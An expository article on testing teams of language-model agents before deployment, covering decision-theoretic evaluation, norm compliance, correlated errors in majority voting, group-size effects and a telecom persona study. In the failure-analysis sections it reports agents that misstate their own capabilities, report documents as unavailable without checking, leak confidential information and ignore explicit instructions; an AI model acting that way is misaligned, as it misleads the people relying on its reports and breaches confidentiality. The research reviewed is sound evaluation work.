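# Testing teams of language-model agents before deployment: optimality, guideline adherence and emergent behaviour

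## Agent teams, validation and the three branches of decision theory

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. An *agent* is a language model with instructions, tools and often a memory, so that it can answer questions and also take actions such as looking up an order, running code or sending a payment. An *agent team*, usually called a multi-agent system in the research literature, is a group of agents that exchange messages or hand work on to reach a shared result. Anyone who wants to deploy such a team first needs to test whether it does the job acceptably. One recent approach to testing borrows its structure from decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose.

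### What makes an agent, and what makes a team

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, break an agent down into the parts that developers add around the model. A profile sets the agent's role. Short-term memory is the text the model can take in at one time, while long-term memory is a store outside the model that the agent can search. Planning splits a large task into steps. Tools connect the agent to the world. The developer describes each tool in ordinary words, the model writes a call that names the tool and the values to pass to it, and the surrounding software runs the call and returns the result as text. Whether the agent picks the right tool therefore depends on how the model interprets the descriptions, which makes agents flexible but also hard to predict.

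The profile may include much more than a job title. A *persona* is a written specification of an agent's priorities, its tolerance for risk and its manner of working. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests how faithfully models keep to assigned characters, one of which is a cowboy who names a trusty horse as his favourite means of transport. *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN* (Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies a team of agents that manages mobile networks. The team's risk-averse planner avoids uncertain steps, and its throughput-focused coordinator puts the volume of traffic first. A persona of this kind should change what the agent treats as a good result, as well as its tone.

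To join agents into a team, a developer gives them different roles and a way to pass work along. For example, when a customer writes to an online shop that it has charged her twice for a kettle, a triage agent reads the message and hands the conversation to a billing agent. The billing agent finds the two payments and passes the case to a refund agent, which returns the money. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses a similar trio to illustrate the *hand-off*, in which a specialist takes over. The guide also describes a manager pattern, in which one main agent (often called an orchestrator) calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer.

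Other teams share a task list as well as a conversation. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature, off by default, that runs several copies of a coding agent as a team. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* describes how one session leads and starts the others, a shared list records which tasks depend on which, and a mailbox lets teammates message each other directly instead of only reporting to the lead. The list works as a shared memory, so an error in it reaches every agent that reads it.

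### Verification, validation and monitoring

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether a finished system meets its specification, from *validation*, checking whether it is fit for its use. A system can meet its specification and still be unfit for its use.

Suppose the shop's specification allows the refund agent to pay up to £50 by itself and requires a person to approve anything above that. A tester submits claims for £49, £50 and £51, and the agent handles all three correctly, so the shop has verified that it follows this rule. Now suppose the triage agent opens a new case for every message, and a customer who is owed nothing writes three times and collects three payments of £40. No agent has broken the specification, but a shopkeeper would not call the team fit for use. Specifications for language-model agents are often even looser ("be fair to the customer"), so there is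 little to verify and testers must rely mostly on validation.

*Pre-deployment validation* means gathering evidence, before release, that the system is fit for its intended use. Monitoring gathers evidence after release, from real work. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, illustrates the difference with building regulations. Building-compliance software checks a design document once, before construction starts, whereas agents that make decisions every day need their behaviour checked continuously.

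This is a good argument for monitoring, but the earlier tests are still needed. A monitor that detects a wrong payment an hour later is too late to prevent it, and some mistakes are expensive. The same agenda distinguishes *regimentation*, which makes a violation impossible by construction, from *enforcement*, which detects and punishes it. Payment software that rejects any unapproved transfer above £50, whatever the agent writes, is an example of regimentation, though it would not have stopped the three payments of £40.

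### Three ways to study a decision

Decision theory offers more than one standard for judging whether a team of agents is fit for use. Writers on the subject had usually worked with two categories, how people ought to decide and how they do. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky added a third, because neither covered the question that most concerned them, which was how real people, with their limited attention and mixed feelings, can choose better.

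*Normative* analysis works out what an ideal, fully rational decision maker would choose. It starts from axioms such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and typically ends in a rule such as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. *Descriptive* analysis studies what decision makers actually do and why. *Prescriptive* analysis looks for guidance that helps a limited decision maker do better. Bell and colleagues judge the first by its theoretical adequacy, the second by its fit with observed choices and the third by its practical value, so an objection to one need not apply to the others. For example, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A descriptive theory has to account for such preferences, and an adviser may try to correct them, but transitivity can still hold as an ideal.

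Their best illustration applies all three branches to a single choice. McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after one year and 38 after five. For treatment B the figures are 100, 79 and 26. Some participants saw the results as numbers of survivors and others saw them as the equivalent numbers of deaths. The descriptive finding is that 37% of those shown survivors preferred B, compared with 61% of those shown deaths.

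Under normative decision theory, an ideal chooser would pick the same treatment in both versions because they contain the same information. Her choice depends on how much she values each length of life, and the axioms do not specify those values.

The prescriptive part is the most ingenious. Bell and colleagues imagine a hesitant Ms Jones and an urn with 100 balls, each with one label for what happens under A and another for what happens under B. It is possible to pair the labels so that 78 balls show the same outcome under both treatments. Set those aside. On the 22 that remain, A brings death during treatment on 10 and more than five years of life on 12, while B brings one to five years on 21 and less than a year on 1. Next, tilt the comparison against A: give it 11 deaths and 11 long survivals, and give B one to five years on all 22. If Ms Jones would still take A's even chance over B's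 certainty, she should prefer A in the original problem too. (If she would not, nothing follows, since the adviser has loaded the dice.)

The device relies on normative axioms, but it should be judged by whether it helps her, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. If it matters to her whether she will be told what the other treatment would have brought, the reduction has omitted something relevant to her choice.

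Samuel and colleagues applied the three branches to agents. Their normative task tests whether an agent chooses the action expected of its persona. Three prescriptive tasks cover its manner of speech, its consistency with the persona and its control of toxic language, and a descriptive task has the agent explain an action. The labels are the same as in decision theory, but some of the meanings changed. For Bell and colleagues, prescriptive work succeeds if the guidance improves decisions, whereas here an agent scores well if it *follows* the guidance, even if the guidance is poor. The descriptive branch now covers how a decision maker explains what it does, rather than what it does. Bell and colleagues list whether people really do as they say among the questions for descriptive research. Nezami and colleagues stay closer to the original sense of "descriptive", since their third part measures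 how the agents and the team behave over a run.

A *normative evaluation* of the refund agent would score whether refunding £40 was the best available decision on that claim. A *prescriptive evaluation* would score whether the agent checked the order history first, as its instructions require. A *behavioural evaluation* would record what the agent and its teammates do over a thousand claims.

### Two meanings of "normative"

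Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems used "normative" in their own way long before language models arrived. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) take it to mean conforming to or based on norms, and a norm to be a principle of right action that binds the members of a group. They explicitly set aside other dictionary senses of "norm", including "an authoritative standard or model", which is roughly the sense decision theorists need. They also report the sociologist Therborn's distinction between acting because something is right and acting because it leads to an end, and optimality belongs with the second.

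Deontic logic is the logic of norms in this sense, with operators for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F, for "forbidden"). *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norm-following agents, gives exact conditions for a violation. O(p | q) means "in circumstances q, p is obligatory". An agent violates this obligation when the system's knowledge base entails q but does not entail p. It violates a prohibition Fp when the knowledge base entails p. An exception, meaning a permission not to do p in circumstances that obtain, can defeat an obligation. For the refund agent, suppose q is "the claim exceeds £50" and p is "a person has approved it". If the record shows a claim of £80 and no approval, and no exception is in force, the agent has violated the obligation, however much good the payment did.

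The phrase "normative compliance" can therefore mean two things. Nezami and colleagues use it for adherence to criteria of optimality, while a reader familiar with the work of Boella and colleagues would take it to mean that the agents met their obligations and respected their prohibitions. An agent can do either without doing the other. If the shop has plainly charged someone twice for an £80 coat and the refund agent pays at once, the payment may be best for everybody and still break the approval rule. An agent that sends every claim to a person, even those for £5, breaks no rule but is nearly useless. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) describe an invented case with higher stakes, in which a child under three asks a household robot for large scissors to cut paper. Fetching them is the most direct way to fulfil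 the request but would violate two norms, so the robot offers safety scissors instead, if the mother consents.

A measure of optimality can include norms to some extent, by subtracting a penalty for each violation. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and if it is finite, the best-scoring agent will break the rule whenever the gain is large enough, which an absolute prohibition should rule out. An infinite penalty avoids this, but it amounts to keeping the norm as a separate constraint. It seems better to keep two scores, called "optimality" and "norm compliance".

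### Formal rules and instructions in prose

In the classical systems that Boella and colleagues had in mind, a designer writes the norms in machine-readable form. Bădică and colleagues give the example of an agent that must pay a fee if it enters a park. The agent's reasoning engine processes the rule directly, and a guardian agent can watch for breaches and impose fines. Each message also carries a label, such as "request", that explicitly identifies its purpose. A designer can then prove that certain bad states, such as gridlock, will never arise if the agents follow the rules.

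Boella and colleagues treat norms as soft constraints that agents may break, so a complete design must also state what happens after a breach. Savarimuthu and colleagues add that symbolic rules are brittle and that giving agents all the norms in advance is unrealistic when norms keep changing.

Language-model agents avoid much of the brittleness of classical agents, but their designers cannot prove that they will follow their norms. Those norms come partly from training and partly from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, such as "Respect user privacy". There is no formula to check, and Bădică and colleagues consider it practically impossible to know how the model represents a concept like privacy. Coordination is also informal. If one agent announces that it will summarise the meeting notes, the others will probably leave that task to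 it. The same prompt can produce different responses, so agents that follow a rule in one run may break it in the next, and testers can only estimate how often they follow it.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent picks up a group's unwritten rules, as a new employee does. It placed a newcomer among agents that discussed exam questions and enforced a hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others replied only "No response." and withheld their reasoning, which would have helped it answer. With only a memory of past discussions, the newcomer largely failed to learn the norms, even in a version powered by Claude Sonnet. Adding a component for inferring norms helped, though unevenly, and the agents then also copied the group's irrelevant habits, even under an explicit penalty. The newcomer itself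 was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, and the norms were deliberately arbitrary, so the result may not carry over to ordinary office conventions that a large model has met in training. Still, it suggests that a developer who relies on a convention should write it down and then test whether agents follow it.

Some researchers want to constrain language models with formal rules again. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) proposes explicit permissions and prohibitions for programming agents, with a component that checks goals and plans before the agent acts and a monitor that catches breaches as they happen, for example by blacking out sensitive data. Bădică and colleagues also expect future systems to be hybrids. Formal rules suit the £50 limit very well, but nobody has a formula for "Be fair to the customer", and a monitor for fairness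 would probably have to be another language model.

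## Why teams of similar or loosely specified agents are hard to test

A second language model that checks the first is useful only if it catches the first one's mistakes. Suppose the shop's refund agent approves one in ten of the false claims it receives, and a reviewing agent, on its own, also approves one in ten. If their errors are independent, both approve one false claim in a hundred. If the reviewer is a copy of the refund agent and approves the same false claims, one in ten still gets through. A tester who examined each agent separately would record the same scores in both cases.

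### Three kinds of homogeneity

The members of a *homogeneous team* share a model, instructions or a decision strategy. A team can be uniform in one of these and varied in another.

Copies of one model share whatever it learned in training, including its misconceptions, even if the developer gives each copy a different persona. Agents that run on different models but have the same system prompt share the errors in that prompt. If it gives the returns period as 30 days when the shop allows 14, every agent will approve late returns. Agents with different models and different prompts may still share a decision strategy, such as believing the customer's account, or waiting for a teammate's answer and repeating it. A shared strategy is harder to spot because it need not be written in any file, so the tester can only infer it from what the agents do.

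Agents that differ in only one respect can still make some different errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers in recordings of city council meetings using three classifiers that run on the same model but take different forms of input. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were errors that the other two did not make, and a majority vote of the three was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

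Agents built on different models can also make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against measuring a team's diversity by the number of providers or model families, since that count may overstate it.

### What correlated errors do to a vote

The usual argument for putting a decision to several agents is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. If voters decide independently and each is right with a probability above one half, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For five agents that are each right 80% of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

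10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five agents are right. Five agents that are always wrong at the same time are right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

Most teams fall somewhere between. Let r be the average correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The effective number of voters in a team of n is then

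n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The expression for the effective number comes from comparing variances. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, where p is each agent's accuracy. The second factor is 1 when voters are independent. Correlation makes the share as noisy as it would be in a smaller group of independent voters, and the effective number is the size of that group. With five agents and r = 0.6, it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding agents would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is about 1.7.

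The effective number does not settle how often the majority is right, since errors with the same correlation can follow different patterns. In one simple pattern, all five agents give the same answer in 60% of cases, as if one agent had decided for all of them, and decide independently in the other 40%. The correlation is then exactly 0.6 and the majority is right 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.94 of the time, or about 86%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses another pattern, in which a hidden factor pushes all the members towards error at once. If that factor has a weight ρ, the error rate of an ever larger team approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6 this works out at 14%, however many agents vote. (The weight ρ is the correlation between the agents' hidden scores, so it is not quite the same quantity as r.)

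To estimate r, a tester has to give every team member the same cases and record which ones each gets wrong. Even precise accuracy scores do not include this information.

### How often language models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it considers only the questions both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer, so that two good models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, they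 did so 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance.

Sharing a developer increased the agreement by roughly seven percentage points on the first leaderboard, and sharing a base architecture increased it by roughly eight. But even a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for developer and architecture, so improving the individual models may make a mixed team less varied.

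In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for effective voters to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

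The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation that kept each model's pattern of errors but made the votes independent, the panel's accuracy rose to about 94%. Some of the "errors" are departures from a narrow human majority, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on. But unanimity was also a weaker sign of correctness than it appears. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, and nine independent voters of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong in the same way.

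*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a specialised field. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing voting with the best model slightly undervalues voting, since a developer without an answer key would not know which model was best. Still, the results show that a team can choose a wrong answer by vote even when at least one member nearly always has the right one.

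*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who both give an event a 40% chance will therefore err in the same direction whether or not it happens, even if they reasoned separately. Some of the answers may also have been in the training data. Models probably share forecasting errors, but these correlations overstate how much of the similarity comes from the models themselves.

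*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the more general question of how much agreement to expect. Many models will fail the same hard questions even if they have nothing special in common, so how much of their agreement counts as "excess" depends on the baseline. Shared failures make a vote less reliable whatever their cause, but the cause matters when the developer looks for a remedy. A different model may help if the cause is shared training, but probably not if the evidence in the case is misleading for every model.

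A shop can also require more than a bare majority, such as four of five agents, to approve a large refund. This protection also depends on how correlated the agents' errors are, since agents that fall for the same false claims will reach the higher threshold together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and used it to choose thresholds when a false approval and a false refusal are not equally harmful.

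### Talking makes agents more alike

These figures concern models that answer separately, but members of a team usually read each other's messages. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured the effect of this in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They had teams of up to 30 agents answer questions, read their teammates' answers and revise their own twice. They then calculated an effective team size from the spread of final answers, so that a team whose members all give the same answer has an effective size of one.

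On difficult arithmetic problems, a team of 30 copies of a small Qwen model had an effective size of about 1.8 after debate, compared with about 6 when the agents revised their answers without seeing their teammates' answers. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents had no more diversity than a single agent, but the copies had agreed almost completely before the debate. Agreement on a right answer also lowers effective size, so a low value indicates redundancy and not necessarily error.

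Debate still improved many individual answers. To find out why, Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the teammates' answers with answers to unrelated questions. On the arithmetic problems, the agents improved about as much as when they reconsidered their own work. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore came from giving the agents a second attempt. A developer who compares a debating team only with a single agent that answers once could easily credit the team with a gain that one agent would make by checking its work.

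### Group size can change the result

Even if the members are identical, the behaviour of three may be a poor guide to that of three hundred. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters. No agent sees the whole group or earns anything for a group-wide convention, yet nearly all the groups settled on a single word.

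Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, most of them with social connotations, such as "man" and "woman". Within each population, all agents used the same model and instructions and differed only in what they had experienced. Each agent's choice depends on a short memory with only 1,365 possible states, so the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each state. They checked that simulations based on this table matched direct runs with the models, then used it to simulate large groups.

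In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways. It sometimes amplified a preference. Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of them chose "Mexican" even more often. It also created preferences, as when agents that were neutral between "White" and "African" usually converged on "African". Sometimes it reversed a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay". Similar individual preferences also led to different group choices in different models. All four models treated "her" and "his" almost alike at first, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

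The outcome was also more predictable in larger groups. When the choice was between "White" and "African", groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of a hundred in 98% and groups of a thousand in nearly all. In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance soon fills every agent's memory. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and a slight systematic bias in the agents' responses determines the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

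Suppose a tester runs the three-agent version 20 times and "African" wins 12 times. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 20 throws about a quarter of the time, so the tester has no good reason to suspect a bias. The same agents, deployed by the thousand, would choose that word every time. With more runs at size three, the tester would eventually detect the 60% rate, but not its rise to 100% in larger groups. A tester who tried Llama on "straight" and "gay" with fewer than six agents would miss the reversal.

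The naming game is far simpler than most real work. It has no correct answer, every agent can meet every other, and none of the populations mixed models. "Misalignment" here means a difference between the group's choice and its members' initial preferences, which is not necessarily harmful. Flint and colleagues still found the main effect of size when agents exchanged short justifications with their choices. Similarly, if agents in a refund team look up how colleagues handled the last few borderline claims, an early run of generous decisions could plausibly become the whole team's custom.

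Bertalanič and Fortuna report a more hopeful result. They modelled the correlation between agents as cN^(−β), where N is the team size and c and β are estimated from data. Using estimates from teams of two, three and five agents, they predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of no more than 12%. This is compatible with Flint and colleagues' findings, because Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted how much agents duplicate one another, which changed smoothly with team size, whereas the naming game shows that what agents agree on can change abruptly. Small pilots are therefore useful for deciding whether more agents are worth their cost. To find out what the team will do, the tester should also run it at the size the developer intends to deploy and at a few intermediate sizes.

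### Roles that do not define a correct result

Customs that develop among agents can fill gaps in their instructions, and looser instructions leave more gaps. Suppose a complaints agent's only instruction is to "resolve complaints fairly", and a kettle arrives three days late. In one run the agent refunds the delivery charge, in the next it sends a £10 voucher, and in the third it apologises and closes the case. The tester can record that the responses differ but cannot count the errors, because the instruction does not define which responses would be errors.

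Loose specification undermines two of the three kinds of evaluation. Normative evaluation needs a way to rank the available decisions, and prescriptive evaluation needs a guideline that an agent can be seen to follow or ignore. Behavioural evaluation can still show how much the responses vary, but not how much variation is acceptable. If the tester invents a standard afterwards, the score measures whether the agents happened to interpret a word such as "fairly" as the tester did.

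In a team the problem gets worse because one agent's interpretation becomes the next agent's input. The refund agent may reasonably return the full price if the complaints agent describes the late kettle as "not delivered as promised", but pay nothing if the description is "minor delay". The refund agent behaves sensibly when tested alone on either description.

A specification can leave some cases to the agent's judgement and still let the tester recognise a failure. The shop could say, for example, that any remedy worth up to £10 is acceptable for a delay of less than a week, that a full refund is not, and that the agent must always reply.

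### What goes wrong in recorded runs

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common such problems are. They collected 1,642 traces (logs of what agents wrote and did) from seven frameworks for building agent teams, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. System design accounted for 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and inadequate checking of the work for 23.5%. In a subset of 210 traces, the shares were 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%.

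Human annotators applied the categories consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that did the same labelling reached 0.77. This agreement does not show that a label identifies the cause of a failure, which is harder to establish from a log.

Better instructions would prevent some of the failures counted in the first figure, but many would remain. Later work, such as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), calls the category "specification and system design failures", but it covers agents that ignore a clear instruction, repeat finished steps or lose track of the conversation, as well as agents with vague roles. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a team asked to program the word game Wordle used a fixed list of words, and did so again after the request explicitly ruled one out. Correcting the role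 specifications alone did raise one team's success rate by 9.4%.

Teams can fail even when their instructions are exact. *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for running different team designs, includes one design in which a recruiting agent must list its teammates in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors made up between 22% and 57% of all errors, depending on the set of questions. Newer and larger models should follow formats more reliably, so shares like these apply only to the models tested.

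*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 2,500 runs with 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations and each held private documents, so the setting is less cooperative than a typical company's team. Whether one agent contacted another depended mostly on the wording of the task. Agents with a full directory of colleagues often wrote to nobody unless the task said that a colleague had a particular document. In a legal case, one agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted held the file.

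To test whether agents look for help when they need it, a task must not mention the colleague's documents. But if an agent then fails, the cause may as easily be the standing instructions in the surrounding software as the agent's judgement. Shekkizhar and colleagues still recommend testing with such hidden gaps, and also checking that agents know their own capabilities. One agent claimed that it had no web access because its browser tool was off, though it could have fetched pages another way.

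Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no case in which an agent went back to the source to check a colleague's factual claim. One mistaken agent can therefore mislead an otherwise competent team. A good final result also does not prove that the work behind it was sound. In a dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information. Automated tools did much of the labelling in this study, and the researchers claim that these failures occur but make no claim about how often.

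If developers could predict failures from a team's design, testers would know where to look. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that this is feasible and compares three cases with Cemri and colleagues' failure categories. When agents criticised each other's views, they abandoned a correct minority opinion. When they worked in sequence, later agents issued a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had any real evidence. In the third case, agents drifted towards a midpoint, which did not fit any single category. Three cases are too few to support a general method, but the first two suggest useful tests for debating teams and pipelines.

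### The case for keeping a team uniform

Uniform teams have a considerable advantage in testing, although a developer might want to vary everything because of the evidence on shared errors. Flint and colleagues could simulate thousands of agents because one table described them all. With several models, they would have needed a table for each, and the result might also have depended on the proportion of each model and on which agents met.

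Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, varied agents' personas by gender, age group, ethnicity and type of occupation. This gives 48 possible personas for one agent and over 110,000 assignments for a team of three. They called exhaustive testing infeasible and sampled 15 combinations for each setting, five each of high, medium and low diversity.

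The study compared two team structures on four question sets, using four small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In flat teams, three to seven agents answered separately, revised their answers over several rounds and took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions and made the final decision, even against the majority. Flat teams scored 5.26 percentage points higher on average. Statistical tests found clear differences on general common sense and multi-step reasoning, but not on social reasoning or the detection of veiled hate speech. The paper's accuracy table implies an average gap of about eight points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the structure that suits short questions may be wrong for long projects with clear subtasks.

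Adding personas lowered average accuracy slightly, by 1.35 points in flat teams and 0.3 in hierarchical ones, but results varied considerably. As the personas in flat teams became more diverse, accuracy rose modestly on the common-sense questions and became more variable on hate speech. Some hierarchical combinations did well, while others failed to coordinate. When results vary more, a tester needs more runs to learn as much about the team. These personas were demographic descriptions, however, and there is no obvious reason why an agent playing a retired engineer should know more about a multiple-choice question. Personas with different priorities, such as one that protects the customer and one that protects the budget, might have a different effect.

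Mixing models seems to reduce shared errors more. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, only teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents avoided the ceiling on effective size, and changing how the agents communicated did not help. Their models were small too, and Kim and colleagues found that stronger models share more of their errors, so the benefit could shrink as models improve.

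It therefore makes sense to vary the agents only where the team relies on their errors being independent, because uniform agents leave the tester fewer combinations to examine. The shop could run its triage, billing and refund agents on one model and only the reviewer on another. The tester would then give the refund agent and the reviewer the same false claims to see whether the reviewer rejects the ones that the refund agent approves.

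## A three-part test applied to a telecom agent team

Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues applied all three kinds of evaluation to a team of five agents that writes control programs for mobile networks. The agents all ran on the same model, but the researchers varied their personas and tested every combination. They concluded that changing one agent's persona affects its own scores and those of its teammates. Some of their findings are much better supported than others, mainly because of how they defined the scores and chose a baseline.

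### The network and the five agents

A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator's central systems. An open radio access network (Open RAN, or O-RAN) is made of components that different companies can supply, with controllers that run additional software. *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* distinguishes two kinds of program for these controllers: xApps, which handle real-time functions, and rApps, which set longer-term policies. Engineers still write most rApps by hand, and a team of agents might take over some of this work.

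The Leeds group behind the study had already built agents with personas for these networks. *Edge Agentic AI Framework for Autonomous Network Optimisation in O-RAN* (Salama, Nezami and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines personas with several tools and an anomaly-detection agent. *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025) later described a team with the same five roles as the 2026 study. A coordinator receives a request, and a planner proposes several ways to meet it. The coordinator picks one, an allocator turns it into a resource plan in pseudo-code, and a coder translates the plan into a program. An analyser checks the program, and if it finds a fault, the agent responsible tries again.

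The agents can also look things up. The coder uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Here, the passages come from an existing code base. The planner and the allocator use GraphRAG, a variant that searches a graph of linked concepts.

In the 2026 study each agent had a default persona and two alternatives. The allocator, for example, could be an Efficiency Maximizer or a Fairness-Oriented allocator. Three personas for each of five agents give 3⁵ = 243 configurations, and testing each on two tasks gives 486 evaluations. (The paper's abstract calls these "486 persona configurations", which counts every configuration twice.)

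The first task was to share out *physical resource blocks*, the small units of radio spectrum that a base station assigns to users. The allocation had to use as little energy as possible while demand varied by up to 20% either way and every user still received 5 megabits per second. The second task was to balance the load between cells by moving users between them in as few moves as possible. Both tasks had a utilisation target of 60–80% and a ceiling of 90%.

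GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, ran all five agents and judged their work. The agents used a temperature of 0.7, which makes output vary from run to run, and the judge used 0, which makes output nearly repeatable. Nezami and colleagues limited negotiation and refinement to three rounds.

### PersonaGym as the starting point

The scoring method adapts PersonaGym, in which Samuel and colleagues derived five tasks from the three branches of decision theory. A model reads a persona description, picks suitable settings from a pool of 150 and writes ten questions for each task, such as how the agent would survive if it ran out of water in the desert. To anchor the scale, a model also writes a sample answer for every score on every question. The agent then answers in character, and two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, each score the answer from 1 to 5. The PersonaScore is the mean over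 the five tasks.

Samuel and colleagues tested ten models on 200 personas and 10,000 questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 tied for the highest score, 4.51, but the far smaller Llama-3-8B scored 4.49, the same as GPT-4.1. Claude 3 Haiku scored 3.64 because it often refused to play a character. Manner of speech was the hardest task, and seven of the ten models averaged below 4 on it.

Samuel and colleagues compared these scores with human judgement. Five annotators scored 1,500 answers from three older models, and the rank correlation between their overall scores and PersonaScore averaged 0.75. The correlation was sometimes much lower on individual tasks, down to 0.40 for one model's consistency with its persona. The judges could also be too generous. When three models played a 22-year-old writer from London, the judges gave their manner of speech 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while the annotators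 gave it 2, 2 and 3.

Later users of the benchmark have found other limits. *PsyAgent* (2026) reports a higher average PersonaScore for every model it applied its method to, but when it recalculated the gains on 10,000 subsets of the personas, only the two smallest Llama models improved reliably. For the others, the result depended on which personas were chosen or stayed ambiguous. Gulaya points out in *Beyond Recall* (2026) that fidelity to a persona is not the same as predicting how a particular person would respond to a new situation.

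Nezami and colleagues kept the three branches but changed much of the rest. Their judge gives scores between 0 and 1, and they replaced toxicity with ethical conduct. PersonaGym used two judges, neither of which scored its own answers, but this study used GPT-4o mini both to write the text and to grade it. Judges may favour text they wrote themselves, and the study has no second judge to check for this.

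The paper also overstates one difference by describing PersonaGym's normative task as a choice between explicit options, one of which is mathematically optimal. Samuel and colleagues asked open questions and had the judges score the answers, so neither study calculates an optimum.

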